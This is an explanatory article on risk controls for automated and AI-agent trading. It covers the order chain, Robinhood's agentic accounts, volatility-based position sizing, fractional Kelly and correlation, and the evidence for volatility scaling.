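# Risk controls for AI-driven automated trading: volatility-based position sizing, news-sentiment filters and the failures of unsupervised execution

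## How an automated trading system turns a prediction into an order

In automated trading, a computer program chooses and places orders in a financial market. Some programs follow rules that a person wrote out in full. Others act on a learned signal, a suggestion to buy, sell or hold from a model fitted to data. In unsupervised execution, orders reach the market without a person approving each one. Risk controls are limits and checks on the program, meant to keep a wrong prediction or a software fault from costing more than the owner can bear.

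A prediction that a stock will probably rise tomorrow doesn't specify how many shares to buy, what price to accept, when to sell, or what to do if the price falls instead. A program has to decide all of this before it can trade, and a bad decision on any of these points can lose money even when the prediction is right.

### Basic trading terms

A trader with a $100,000 account who buys 200 shares of a $50 stock has a long position of $10,000, which gains $200 for every dollar the price rises and loses $200 for every dollar it falls. In a short position, the trader sells borrowed shares and profits if the price drops. Leverage means using borrowed money to hold a larger position. If the trader puts in $10,000 and borrows another $10,000, they own 400 shares at a leverage of two, and a 10 per cent fall in the price loses them 20 per cent of their own $10,000.

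A market order buys or sells immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so a limit order to buy at $50.10 never costs more than that per share, but it may never trade. Slippage is the gap between the price the trader expected and the one they got. If the expected price was $50 and the program paid $50.15 on average, slippage on 200 shares is $30, or 0.3 per cent of the position. Frequent trading incurs a similar cost on every purchase and sale.

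A stop-loss is an order to sell a position once its price falls to a set level. Someone who buys 200 shares at $50 and sets a stop at $45 plans to lose no more than $1,000. But an ordinary stop-loss becomes a market order when the price reaches that level, so the loss can be larger if the price jumps past it. If the stock closes at $46 and opens the next morning at $40, the shares sell near $40 and the loss is about $2,000.

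Volatility is how much a price typically moves, measured as the standard deviation of its returns. A stock with daily returns of +1, −1, +2 and −2 per cent has a volatility of about 1.6 per cent a day. If one day's return does not depend on the last, multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives an annual volatility of about 25 per cent.

Average true range, or ATR, measures much the same thing in currency units. A day's true range is the largest difference between any two of three prices: the day's high, the day's low and the previous close. Suppose the stock closed at $50 yesterday and traded between $47 and $48.50 today. The high and low are only $1.50 apart, but the true range is $3 because it includes the overnight gap. ATR is the average of these true ranges, usually over 14 days.

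Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. An account that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then slips to $102,000 is in a drawdown of 15 per cent, even though it is still above its starting value. The Sharpe ratio is an account's average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy that earns 12 per cent a year with a volatility of 16 per cent, when the risk-free rate is 4 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

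### The order chain

Between the raw data and a finished trade there are usually seven steps: data, signal, position size, risk checks, order, fill and reconciliation.

An automated trading system uses data on prices, trading volumes and often news. These data can be late, missing or wrong in ways that look plausible. For example, when a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight and shareholders lose nothing, but a price feed that isn't correctly adjusted for the split shows a 50 per cent crash. A program that makes decisions when the market opens must use only information that was public before then, both when it trades and when its builder tests it on past data.

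The model uses the data to produce a signal, which may be a wrong prediction. Even a signal that is right most of the time can lose money. If six trades gain $100 each and four lose $200 each, the signal is right 60 per cent of the time but loses $200 overall.

Position size is the number of shares to trade. When a stock falls by 20 per cent, the account loses 2 per cent if the stock made up 10 per cent of it, and 10 per cent if the stock made up half. Errors at this step often come from wrong units or stale inputs. For example, the code may read a 1 per cent allowance as 1, meaning all of the money, or use a cash balance from before the last purchase.

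The order then goes through risk checks, including pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks it must pass before it reaches the market. A simple one rejects any order worth more than $10,000, but it works only if its inputs are correct. Suppose the price feed shows $5 for the $50 stock. The sizing step divides $10,000 by $5 and sets the order at 2,000 shares. The check multiplies 2,000 by the same wrong $5, gets $10,000, and lets the order through. At the real price the order costs $100,000, which is the whole account. A check that took its price from a second feed would have stopped it.

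An order is a message to the broker that specifies a symbol, a side (buy or sell), a quantity and a type. A program can get any of these fields wrong. It can also send a correct order twice if the connection drops before the broker's confirmation arrives and the program tries again. To prevent this, programs usually give each order a unique identifier so that the broker can reject the duplicate.

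A fill is the trade that results from an order. It may be partial, say 120 shares out of 200, and it may come at a worse price than the program used in its calculations. A market order sent before the opening waits until the market opens, then fills at whatever the opening price is.

Reconciliation, the last step, compares the program's record of its cash and positions with the broker's. A program that skips this step after the partial fill above still records 200 shares, although the account holds only 120. If it later sells 200 and the broker permits short selling, the account will be short 80 shares while the program's record shows no position.

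Each step uses the previous step's result as given, so an early error carries through to the order unless something stops it. A person who approves every order before it is sent is likely to notice one for 2,000 shares when 200 is normal. Under unsupervised execution, only the automatic checks remain at that point.

### Fixed rules, classifiers and trading agents

Programs with the same order chain can differ a great deal in what makes the decision.

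A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote. *Generating Alpha* (Pillai, Ajith and Sumesh, 2026) uses one as a benchmark for its own more elaborate design. The rule compares the 50-day average price with the 200-day average and treats the shorter average crossing the longer one as confirmation of a trend. It also uses the relative strength index (RSI), a gauge from 0 to 100 of how far recent gains outweigh recent losses, to look for stocks that have fallen far enough to rebound. Anyone with the price history can work out what such a rule will do on any day. But the rule does not adapt when the market changes, so a trend rule, for example, tends to trade badly when prices move sideways.

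A trained classifier replaces the written condition with a pattern that an algorithm extracted from past examples. It converts a row of numbers into a label, such as "up" or "down", usually with a probability. Nobody can read the reason for a decision from the model as they could from a written rule. But a classifier that outputs only "up" or "down" cannot order 5,000 shares or pick a stock outside its list, because ordinary code handles everything after the label.

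A trading agent is a program in which a large language model reads market information and chooses trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to 30 September 2026, contrasts such agents with conventional models that only predict prices or returns. It describes an agent's work as a loop of gathering market information, storing past experience, reasoning about what to do, placing trades and adjusting to the results. Of the survey's 185 studies, 80 covered systems that produced tradable actions and were tested in a backtest (a simulation on past data), another simulation, a benchmark or a live market. The other 105 supplied background, including work on language models for finance, stand-alone predictors and specialised tools.

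An agent may take over several steps at once, choosing the stock, the size and the type of order. This flexibility lets a customer describe a strategy in a sentence, but it also allows more kinds of mistakes. The same request can produce different trades on different runs, and the agent can misread an instruction and order the wrong stock or the wrong amount.

### The example system

Pillai and colleagues compare their fixed rule with a system that combines written rules, a classifier and a small language model. This system is the worked example from here on. It trades about 100 large US companies from the S&P 500, takes only long positions, and makes one decision per stock per day. Its prices cover January 2019 to January 2025 and come from yfinance, a free interface to historical market data. Its news headlines and summaries come from Alpha Vantage, a commercial feed, and it keeps only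 articles published before 9:30 a.m. New York time on the trading day.

From the prices, the program calculates a set of technical indicators, which are standard summaries of recent price movement:

- exponential moving averages over 50 and 200 days, which weight recent prices more heavily
- MACD, the gap between a faster and a slower moving average, together with a smoothed version of it that traders call the signal line
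- the 14-day RSI
- Bollinger bands, which mark a range around the average price that widens as volatility rises
- ATR and the standard deviation of returns

The system feeds ten inputs to a classifier built with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The model has 200 trees, each up to six levels deep. Pillai and colleagues trained it on 70 per cent of the pooled histories of several stocks, labelling each example 1 if the stock rose the next day and 0 otherwise. They report that it predicted the direction correctly 63 per cent of the time on the remaining data.

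Two further parts act as switches. One is a regime filter, which averages a stock's daily returns over the last 20 days and labels the stock bullish if the average is positive and bearish otherwise. The other is FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, which rates each article as positive, neutral or negative. The program averages each stock's ratings into a daily score between −1 and +1, and blocks or closes trades when the score is below −0.70.

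The program scores each stock before buying. It gives one point if the classifier predicts a rise, one if the price is above its 50-day average and MACD is above its signal line, and one if RSI is below 30, a common sign that a stock has fallen unusually fast. It buys when the score is at least two, the regime is bullish, the price is above its 200-day average and the account does not already hold the stock. The program can therefore buy without the classifier's support, although a stock that has just fallen hard will seldom also meet the 50-day average and MACD conditions. It uses ATR to set the position size, up to a tenth of available cash.

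The program sells the whole position when any one of four triggers occurs: a predicted fall, a bearish regime, an RSI above 70 or a news score below −0.70. The published rules include no separate stop-loss.

For live use, Pillai and colleagues put the program on a rented Amazon server, where a scheduled job starts it each day before the market opens. It sends orders through the broker Alpaca's programming interface, to either a simulated-money account or a real one. The program keeps logs and emails a confirmation of each trade. The published design includes no step in which a person approves an order. The paper's results, including a 135 per cent return over two years, come from a backtest.

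### How far unsupervised execution has spread

In 2026, at least one large US broker began letting customers run something like the example system without writing code. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) opened a test version of a service that lets customers connect their own AI agents to a separately funded account, at first for stocks only. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* called Robinhood the first major retail brokerage to open both trading and card spending to agents.

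An AI agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts but can trade only in a dedicated account. It can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

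By Robinhood's own counts, its agentic accounts have grown quickly from nothing. In its second-quarter results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported nearly 100,000 customers with agentic accounts holding over $100 million, or about $1,000 each. By then the service also covered options and cryptocurrencies. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 customers and said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, but the tools also look up prices and balances, so the number of trades can't be inferred from it. On the third-quarter earnings call in late October, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

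These numbers are small relative to Robinhood as a whole. The September count is about 0.5 per cent of the 28.4 million funded customers the company had at the end of June, and $250 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the nearly $400 billion it held for customers in the autumn.

The share may rise, because Robinhood has since moved agents into its app, where customers no longer have to connect anything. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. These in-app agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer switches that off. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon". On the same page, the company states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents.

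The account figures include both customers who approve every trade and those who let the agent act alone, so they are an upper limit on unsupervised execution through this service. The true number could be much lower.

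## Setting position size from volatility

A $10,000 position in a small biotechnology company may gain or lose three times as much in a day as a $10,000 position in an electricity company. Sizing from volatility puts less money into the stock that moves more, so that an ordinary bad day loses about the same amount in either. Because the learned signal only picks the stock, an overconfident signal cannot enlarge the position.

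### Sizing from average true range

ATR sizing starts from the loss the trader is willing to take on one trade:

shares = risk budget / (k × ATR)

The risk budget is an amount of money, and k is the distance from the purchase price to the stop-loss, counted in ATRs. For example, a 1 per cent budget on a $100,000 account is $1,000. If a $50 stock has an ATR of $1.50 and k is 2, the stop sits $3 below the purchase price, at $47. The formula gives 333 shares, and selling them at $47 loses $999. If the ATR were $3, the stop would be at $44, the formula would give 166 shares, and the planned loss would still be just under $1,000.

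Raising k makes the position smaller and places the stop further away. If k is small, the stop is so close that ordinary daily movement will often trigger it. Without the stop, the formula still evens out daily movement between stocks, but the risk budget no longer limits any loss. Even with a stop, an overnight gap can carry the price past it.

### Volatility targeting

Volatility targeting sets the share of the account to invest, called the weight:

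weight = target volatility / forecast volatility

The volatility target and the forecast must cover the same period. An annual target of 10 per cent is 10 / √252, or 0.63 per cent a day. If the forecast daily volatility is 1 per cent, the weight is 0.63, and a $100,000 account holds $63,000 of the asset and the rest in cash. If the forecast rises to 3 per cent, the weight falls to 0.21 and the program reduces the position to $21,000.

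Multiplying the ATR formula by the share price and dividing by the account value gives a weight that, like the volatility-targeting weight, shrinks in proportion as the price moves more. To convert between the two formulas, the average daily range is about 1.6 times the daily volatility if the price moves randomly all day. The main difference is that traders usually apply ATR sizing once, at the purchase, and pair it with a stop, while volatility targeting has no stop and the program recalculates the weight for as long as it holds the position.

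### Forecasting volatility

Nobody can observe volatility directly, so the program has to estimate it from past returns. Three estimators are standard.

A rolling window takes the standard deviation of the last 20 or 60 daily returns, say, and gives each day equal weight. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) works with variance, the square of volatility, and updates the previous forecast with the newest return:

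variance forecast = λ × previous forecast + (1 − λ) × (latest return)²

With λ at 0.94, a common choice, a day's return loses half its influence after about 11 trading days. GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, adds a constant that pulls the forecast back towards a long-run average:

variance forecast = ω + α × (latest return)² + β × previous forecast

The builder fits ω, α and β to past data, and the long-run variance is ω / (1 − α − β).

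If a stock has moved 1 per cent a day for months and then falls 5 per cent, a 20-day rolling window raises the daily volatility forecast from 1 per cent to 1.48 per cent. EWMA with λ at 0.94 gives 1.56 per cent, and so does GARCH with α at 0.06, β at 0.89 and a long-run volatility of 1 per cent. With a 10 per cent annual volatility target, all three methods cut the weight only after the fall, from 0.63 to 0.42 under the rolling window and to 0.40 under the other two.

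They differ more afterwards. If the stock goes back to moving 1 per cent a day, the extra variance halves in about 11 trading days under EWMA and in about six under GARCH. The rolling-window forecast stays at 1.48 per cent for four weeks, then returns to 1 per cent overnight when the bad day drops out of the window. The program then raises the weight from 0.42 to 0.63, even though the stock is still moving 1 per cent a day.

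Builders can also train a machine-learning model to forecast volatility. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (Appiah, Trindade and Rachev, 2026) simulates a 10 per cent volatility target on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from January 2020 to November 2026. The simulation caps the fund's weight at 1 and keeps the rest in cash. The fund's volatility over the period was about 20 per cent. The models compared include XGBoost, the method behind the example system's classifier, and a heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which is a linear regression on average variance over the past day, week and month.

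| Forecast | Realised volatility | Yearly trading, as a multiple of the account | Annual return lost if trading costs 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 10.35% | 4.9 | 0.53 points |
| GARCH | 9.93% | 10.7 | 1.15 points |
| HAR | 9.61% | 19.3 | 2.06 points |
| XGBoost, 18 inputs | 9.80% | 24.2 | 2.57 points |

Every forecast in the table came within 0.4 points of the target, but the XGBoost version traded about five times as much as EWMA. The simulation covers one fund and is idealised, since it trades at the same closing price the forecast uses. That shortcut doesn't affect the trading column, which counts only changes in the target weight.

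Bianco and Bernardi (2026), in *Flexible variational approximations for stochastic volatility-managed portfolios*, report a similar pattern in almost a century of monthly returns. They start with a common rule that divides by the previous month's variance. Because that figure is noisy, the rule often required more than ten times the capital of the original portfolio. Smoothing the forecasts reduced both borrowing and trading, and the most accurate forecasts did not reliably produce the best portfolios after costs. EWMA is a sensible default for a small automated system because it is simple and stores only one number per stock.

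### Caps, floors and rebalancing bands

Dividing by a volatility forecast is dangerous when the forecast is small. With a 15 per cent annual target and a daily volatility of 0.3 per cent, the formula gives a weight of 3.15, more than three times the account. If daily volatility then returns to 1 per cent, the account runs at 50 per cent annual volatility until the estimator catches up. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of a gold futures strategy with the same 15 per cent target, caps the weight at 2 for this reason. A cap also protects an unsupervised program against a frozen price feed. If the feed repeats one price for days, measured volatility falls towards zero and the formula gives an enormous position.

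Index publishers have to write their choices down, so their rulebooks show what practitioners use. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* defines the exposure of its risk-control indices as the smaller of a maximum and the ratio of target to realised volatility, with the volatility measured a set number of days earlier. The maximum varies a great deal:

- In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Risk Control 2.0 Indices Methodology*, weights run from 0 to 100 per cent, except for one index that may reach 150 per cent.
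- S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Engle VT Indices Methodology* pairs an 8 per cent target with a maximum effective exposure of 150 per cent. Its forecasts come from research by Robert Engle, the economist who devised the family of models that includes GARCH.
- S&P Dow Jones Indices also runs a pair of futures indices with a 40 per cent target and a cap of 400 per cent.

A long-only program in a cash account has no use for a cap above 100 per cent.

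An exposure floor keeps some money invested however volatile the market gets. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Defined Volatility Indices Methodology* sets one at 25 per cent for indices that reset their exposure each week using implied volatility, the forecast contained in option prices. A floor gives up control of risk when risk is highest. With a 10 per cent volatility target, a 25 per cent floor applies once forecast volatility passes 40 per cent a year, and at 60 per cent the account's expected volatility is 15 per cent. A builder whose priority is limiting losses should leave the floor at zero.

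The rebalancing band prevents trades too small to matter. The program calculates the ideal weight every day but trades only if the ideal and current weights differ by more than a set amount. With a band of 0.05 and a current weight of 0.63, a rise in forecast daily volatility from 1 to 1.05 per cent moves the ideal weight to 0.60, and the program does nothing. A rise to 1.2 per cent moves it to 0.52, and the program sells.

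S&P's rulebook also allows a maximum daily change, which spreads large trades over several days. With a maximum of 0.10 a day, the cut from 0.63 to 0.21 takes five days, and the account carries too much risk on the first four. The published rule limits both increases and cuts, but a program built to limit losses can apply the maximum to increases only.

Another refinement measures the portfolio's own recent volatility and corrects the weight when that volatility drifts from the target. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (Devanathan, Rueter and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an S&P 500 fund from 2000 to 2024. The correction cut the average gap between running volatility and the 15 per cent target from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, but increased trading about twelvefold. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the test scored the portfolio on the same kind of running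 estimate that steers the correction, and volatility over the full period was 14.9 per cent with or without the correction. The settings are also aggressive for an unsupervised system. When running volatility reaches only 15.3 per cent, the correction starts pushing the position towards about 37 per cent of its normal size.

### The growth-optimal fraction

A 10 per cent target reflects how much loss the owner can stand. The Kelly fraction is instead based on the signal's expected profit, and gives the position size at which the account grows fastest in the long run.

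Let R be the asset's return above the risk-free rate over one period, with mean μ and variance σ², and let f be the fraction of the account invested. Over and above the risk-free return, the account is multiplied by 1 + fR each period. Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithm of that number, which for small returns is close to fR − f²R²/2. Since μ is small, the average of R² is close to σ², so

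growth ≈ fμ − f²σ²/2

The first term rises steadily with f, while the second, the cost of volatility, rises with its square. The slope, μ − fσ², reaches zero at

f = μ / σ²

which is the expected excess return over the variance. With an excess return of 4 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, f is 0.04 / 0.04, or 1, and the account grows 2 per cent a year faster than the risk-free rate.

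*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) traces the rule to a 1956 paper by Kelly and lists the two main criticisms of the rule as large short-term swings and high sensitivity to estimation error. Estimation error is the more serious problem for a learned signal. In the next table, the true excess return stays at 4 per cent and the volatility at 20 per cent, and only what the model's builder believes changes.

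| Believed excess return | Full Kelly weight | Growth | Half Kelly weight | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 4% | 1 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 8% | 2 | 0.0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 12% | 3 | −6.0% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

With full Kelly sizing, estimating half the true return reduces growth by a quarter. Estimating twice the true return eliminates growth, and estimating three times the true return shrinks the account steadily even though the signal is profitable. Half Kelly gives up some growth when the estimate is right, but its growth stays positive for every estimate in the table.

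Errors of this size are typical. For an asset with 20 per cent volatility and a true average return of 4 per cent, four years of data estimate that return with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Volatility is much easier to estimate. One year of daily returns gives it to within about 5 per cent of its value if returns are normally distributed, and somewhat less precisely in real markets. Almost all the danger in using μ / σ² therefore comes from the estimate of μ.

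The errors also tend to be overstatements, because builders try many models and keep the one with the best past results, which are partly luck. Even a small overstatement can stop the account from growing. In an even-money bet with a 52 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 0.52 − 0.48, or 4 per cent of the account. If a classifier scored 54 per cent on its test data, the formula would stake 8 per cent, and at the true 52 per cent the account would not grow. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) uses the 52 per cent bet to show that staking two thirds of the Kelly amount slows growth but also reduces the swings.

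How large should the fraction be? Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives an answer under simple assumptions. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of all the strategies a researcher might try are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the estimate of any one of them has a standard error of τ. The best fraction of Kelly is then

s² / (s² + τ²)

The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 / √(years of data), so four years of data give a τ of 0.5. If s is also 0.5, the best fraction is one half. With one year of data, τ is 1 and the best fraction falls to one fifth. Under the same assumptions, full Kelly produces no growth when τ equals s and loses money when τ is larger. Nobody knows s precisely, so one half is better treated as an upper limit for a signal with a few years of data.

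Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) warn in *Optimal Betting* that estimation errors can lead to over-betting and ruin. They cite results showing that fractional Kelly is equivalent to full Kelly on estimates shrunk towards a cautious value. Li adds that if training has already shrunk the model's predictions properly, cutting the bet again corrects for the same uncertainty twice, although this errs on the side of caution.

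Kelly sizing invests μ / σ² of the account, which gives the account a volatility of μ / σ, the signal's Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, full Kelly therefore means an annual volatility of 50 per cent, which few people could tolerate. A 10 per cent volatility target on the same signal is one fifth of Kelly. When volatility triples, volatility targeting cuts the position to a third, while Kelly cuts it to a ninth if the expected return hasn't changed.

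### Auditing the example system's rule

Pillai and colleagues describe their sizing as a risk-parity approach, meaning one that gives each position a similar amount of risk. Their program buys the smaller of two share counts, each rounded down:

shares = min(0.01 × cash / ATR, 0.1 × cash / price)

The left-hand term is ATR sizing with a 1 per cent risk budget and k equal to 1. The right-hand term is a cap of 10 per cent of cash. The cap is the smaller of the two whenever 0.1 / price is less than 0.01 / ATR, that is, whenever ATR is below 10 per cent of the price. With $100,000 in cash and a $100 stock, the rule works out like this:

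| ATR | Shares from the ATR term | Shares from the cap | Shares bought | Loss if the price falls by one ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 | 100 | 100 | $200 |
| $4 | 250 | 100 | 100 | $400 |
| $12 | 83 | 100 | 83 | $996 |

When the ATR doubles from $2 to $4, the program buys the same 100 shares and takes twice the risk. An ATR of 10 per cent of the price corresponds to an annual volatility near 100 per cent. Large US companies usually have a volatility between 20 and 40 per cent, so for most of the system's stocks, on most days, volatility does not change the position size, and the program spends a tenth of the available cash.

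Spending 10 per cent of available cash on each purchase makes position size depend on something unrelated to risk. If the program starts with $100,000 and updates its cash balance after each purchase, the first stock gets $10,000, the second $9,000 and the tenth about $3,900, so the order of the program's list determines which stocks get the most money. If it reads the balance once and sends all its orders together, twelve buy signals on one morning produce orders worth 120 per cent of the cash. The published algorithm doesn't specify which method it uses.

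A second problem is that the 1 per cent figure limits the loss only if the program sells when the price has fallen by one ATR, and it has no such exit. In the $2 case, the stock can fall past $98 to $80 without any price level triggering a sale. The program's four exits may not respond either. A stock that gains 15 per cent over 19 days and then drops 10 per cent in one still has a positive 20-day average return, so the regime filter still labels it bullish. A sharp drop lowers the RSI, moving it away from the level that triggers a sale. The news filter triggers a sale only on bad news, and the remaining exit requires a predicted fall from the same classifier that may have prompted the purchase.

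The cap limits the loss here. With 100 shares, a 10 per cent fall costs $1,000, or 1 per cent of the account, and a total collapse costs 10 per cent. This limit is reasonable, but it differs from the one the formula appears to set.

*Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to write trading bots. The bots place their exits further away when volatility is higher, but the order size comes from a capital allocation. With $10,000 in each of two assets, an exit 4 per cent away loses $400 and an exit 12 per cent away loses $1,200, so the more volatile asset carries three times the planned loss. ATR sizing works only when the same distance sets both the size and the exit.

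Repairing the example system's rule takes two changes. One is a stop at k ATRs, placed as a real order with the broker. The other is a smaller risk budget. In general the cap binds whenever

ATR / price < risk budget / (k × cap)

with the budget and the cap both written as fractions of cash. With a budget of 0.25 per cent, k at 2 and the same 10 per cent cap, the threshold falls from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent, and the ATR term takes over for most stocks. For the $100 stock, an ATR of $2 then gives 62 shares with a stop at $96, and an ATR of $4 gives 31 shares with a stop at $92. The planned loss is $248 in both cases.

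### Correlated positions

Even a correct per-position rule looks at one stock at a time, and stocks tend to fall together. Correlation measures how closely two returns move in step, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical movement (negative values mean they tend to move in opposite directions). For n positions of equal weight w, each with volatility σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

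portfolio volatility = w × σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Take a fully invested account and stocks with an annual volatility of 30 per cent.

| Correlation | 10 holdings of 10% each | 20 holdings of 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| 0.8 | 27.2% | 27.0% |

Every position in a column is the same size and passes the same check, but as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the account's risk nearly triples with 10 holdings and roughly quadruples with 20. Doubling the number of holdings reduces volatility substantially when stocks are uncorrelated, but by less than one percentage point at a correlation of 0.3 and by almost nothing at 0.8.

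A program driven by one model is likely to hold similar stocks, because it buys only those that pass the same test. The example system buys stocks in rising trends, and Pillai and colleagues report that its gains were strongest in technology and consumer companies. If ten positions of $10,000 each fall 5 per cent on the same day, the account loses $5,000, five times the 1 per cent that the rule appears to allow for a single trade.

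Correlation between assets also rises during financial crises, when it does the most damage. Curran, O'Sullivan and Zalla (2022), in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, compared fourteen models of how assets move together and point out that models with constant correlation miss this increase. They also note that a manager who assumes normally distributed returns will underestimate the frequency and size of joint shocks, such as one that hits Apple and Microsoft at once. A crude estimate of correlation is still worth having, since one of the constant-correlation models was among the most consistent in their tests against splitting the money equally, although those tests used small sets of broad portfolios, not individual stocks.

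A program can account for correlation without modelling every pair of holdings. It applies today's weights to each holding's returns over, say, the last 60 days and measures the volatility of the combined returns. It then multiplies every position by the target volatility divided by that figure. With ten holdings and a correlation of 0.3, a 10 per cent target means multiplying every position by 0.55. At a correlation of 0.8 the multiplier is 0.37, even if no single stock has become more volatile.

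If the last 60 days were calm, however, the measured correlation will be too low when a crisis begins. A cautious builder can size for a correlation of 0.8 from the start, but this keeps nearly two thirds of the account in cash in ordinary times. Alternatively, the builder can size for ordinary correlation and rely on an account-wide exposure limit, which doesn't depend on any estimate, to contain losses in the first days of a crash.

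## Checking what volatility scaling protects against

Volatility-based position sizing relies on tomorrow being roughly as turbulent as the past few weeks. It usually is, because turbulent days cluster. There is strong evidence that scaling keeps an account's risk steadier. Evidence is mixed on whether it also earns more return per unit of risk, and most of that evidence comes from stock indices and academic portfolios, not from programs that trade on a learned signal.

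### Steadier risk

Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Volatility Targeting*, applied a 10 per cent volatility target to more than 60 assets, with daily US stock returns going back to 1926. They compared each scaled investment with an unscaled one that had the same volatility over the whole period, so that scaling could not look better just by holding less. For US stocks, the standard deviation of volatility, measured over rolling one-year periods, fell from 4.6 percentage points without scaling to 1.8 with it. Scaling reduced both the losses in the worst months and the gains in the best months. It also made risk steadier in almost all of the 50 futures and currency markets they tested. All six researchers worked for or advised Man Group, an investment firm, but a later test on different data supports their findings.

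Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026) ran that test in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*. They simulated two standard mixes from 2006 to 2026, one with 60 per cent stocks and 40 per cent bonds, the other with 50 per cent stocks, 30 per cent bonds and 20 per cent gold. In the scaled versions, at the end of each month, the program measured the mix's volatility over the last 11 trading days and moved money into cash if it was above 7 per cent a year. The program never borrowed. The results include trading costs.

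| Portfolio | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, fixed | 8.1% | 11.3% | 0.56 | 33.7% | 3% |
| 60/40, 7% target | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.71 | 16.9% | 85% |
| 50/30/20, fixed | 9.1% | 10.3% | 0.70 | 27.1% | 4% |
| 50/30/20, 7% target | 7.8% | 7.3% | 0.82 | 15.9% | 79% |

The scaled 60/40 portfolio held roughly 18 per cent of its money in cash on average, which explains part of its smaller drawdown. A fixed portfolio with that much cash would also have returned about 7 per cent a year, but with a volatility near 9 per cent and a largest drawdown near 28 per cent. So most of the improvement came from holding the cash at the right times, above all in 2008.

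Even so, the scaled portfolios' volatility ranged from about 4 to 12 per cent in individual calendar years, rather than staying at 7 per cent. The fixed mixes' volatility ranged from about 4 to more than 20 per cent.

Keeping volatility steady does not limit the size of any single loss. If one stock moves 1 per cent every day, and another moves about 0.7 per cent on most days but falls 7 per cent on one day in a hundred, both have a daily volatility of about 1 per cent. A 10 per cent annual volatility target therefore gives both a weight of 0.63, and the second stock will cost the account 4.4 per cent on its bad day. In tests on eleven stock portfolios in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek, 2026), a policy trained to protect against the worst tenth of outcomes beat ordinary volatility scaling, mainly when volatility was high and the portfolios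 differed widely in how bad their worst days were.

### Return per unit of risk

The best-known case that volatility scaling raises returns is Moreira and Muir's *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2017). Each month, they multiplied the US stock market's return above the risk-free rate by a constant divided by the previous month's variance. They chose the constant so that overall volatility matched that of holding the market. Dividing by variance, as Kelly sizing does, changes positions more sharply than volatility targeting does.

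From 1926 to 2015 the market's Sharpe ratio was 0.42, and the scaled version's was 0.51. The scaled portfolio also had an alpha, the return left after allowing for how closely it moved with the market, of 4.86 per cent a year. Scaling helped because stocks earned about the same in the month after a turbulent month as after a calm one, but with far more volatility. An investor who cut back after turbulence gave up little return and avoided much of the risk.

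The gain was uneven over time. Alpha was 8.1 per cent a year from 1926 to 1955, 2.1 per cent from 1956 to 1985 and 4.2 per cent from 1986 to 2015. The estimate for the middle period is smaller than its standard error.

Harvey and colleagues also found that scaling raised the Sharpe ratio of US stocks from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.51, but made almost no difference for currencies, commodities or recent bond returns. They attribute this to the tendency of stock volatility to rise when prices fall, which makes scaling sell after losses and buy after gains. This resembles trend-following, which has been profitable historically. How closely scaling resembled trend-following accounted for 45 to 60 per cent of the differences between assets in how much scaling helped. For US bonds from 1963 to 2017, scaling lowered the Sharpe ratio because it held large positions through much of the 1960s and 1970s,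 when bonds were calm and losing money.

Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, challenged the wider claim by testing 103 stock strategies, most of which buy the stocks that rank highest on some trait and short those that rank lowest. Scaling raised the Sharpe ratio of 53 strategies and lowered it for the other 50. The gain was statistically significant for only eight, most of them momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and short recent losers.

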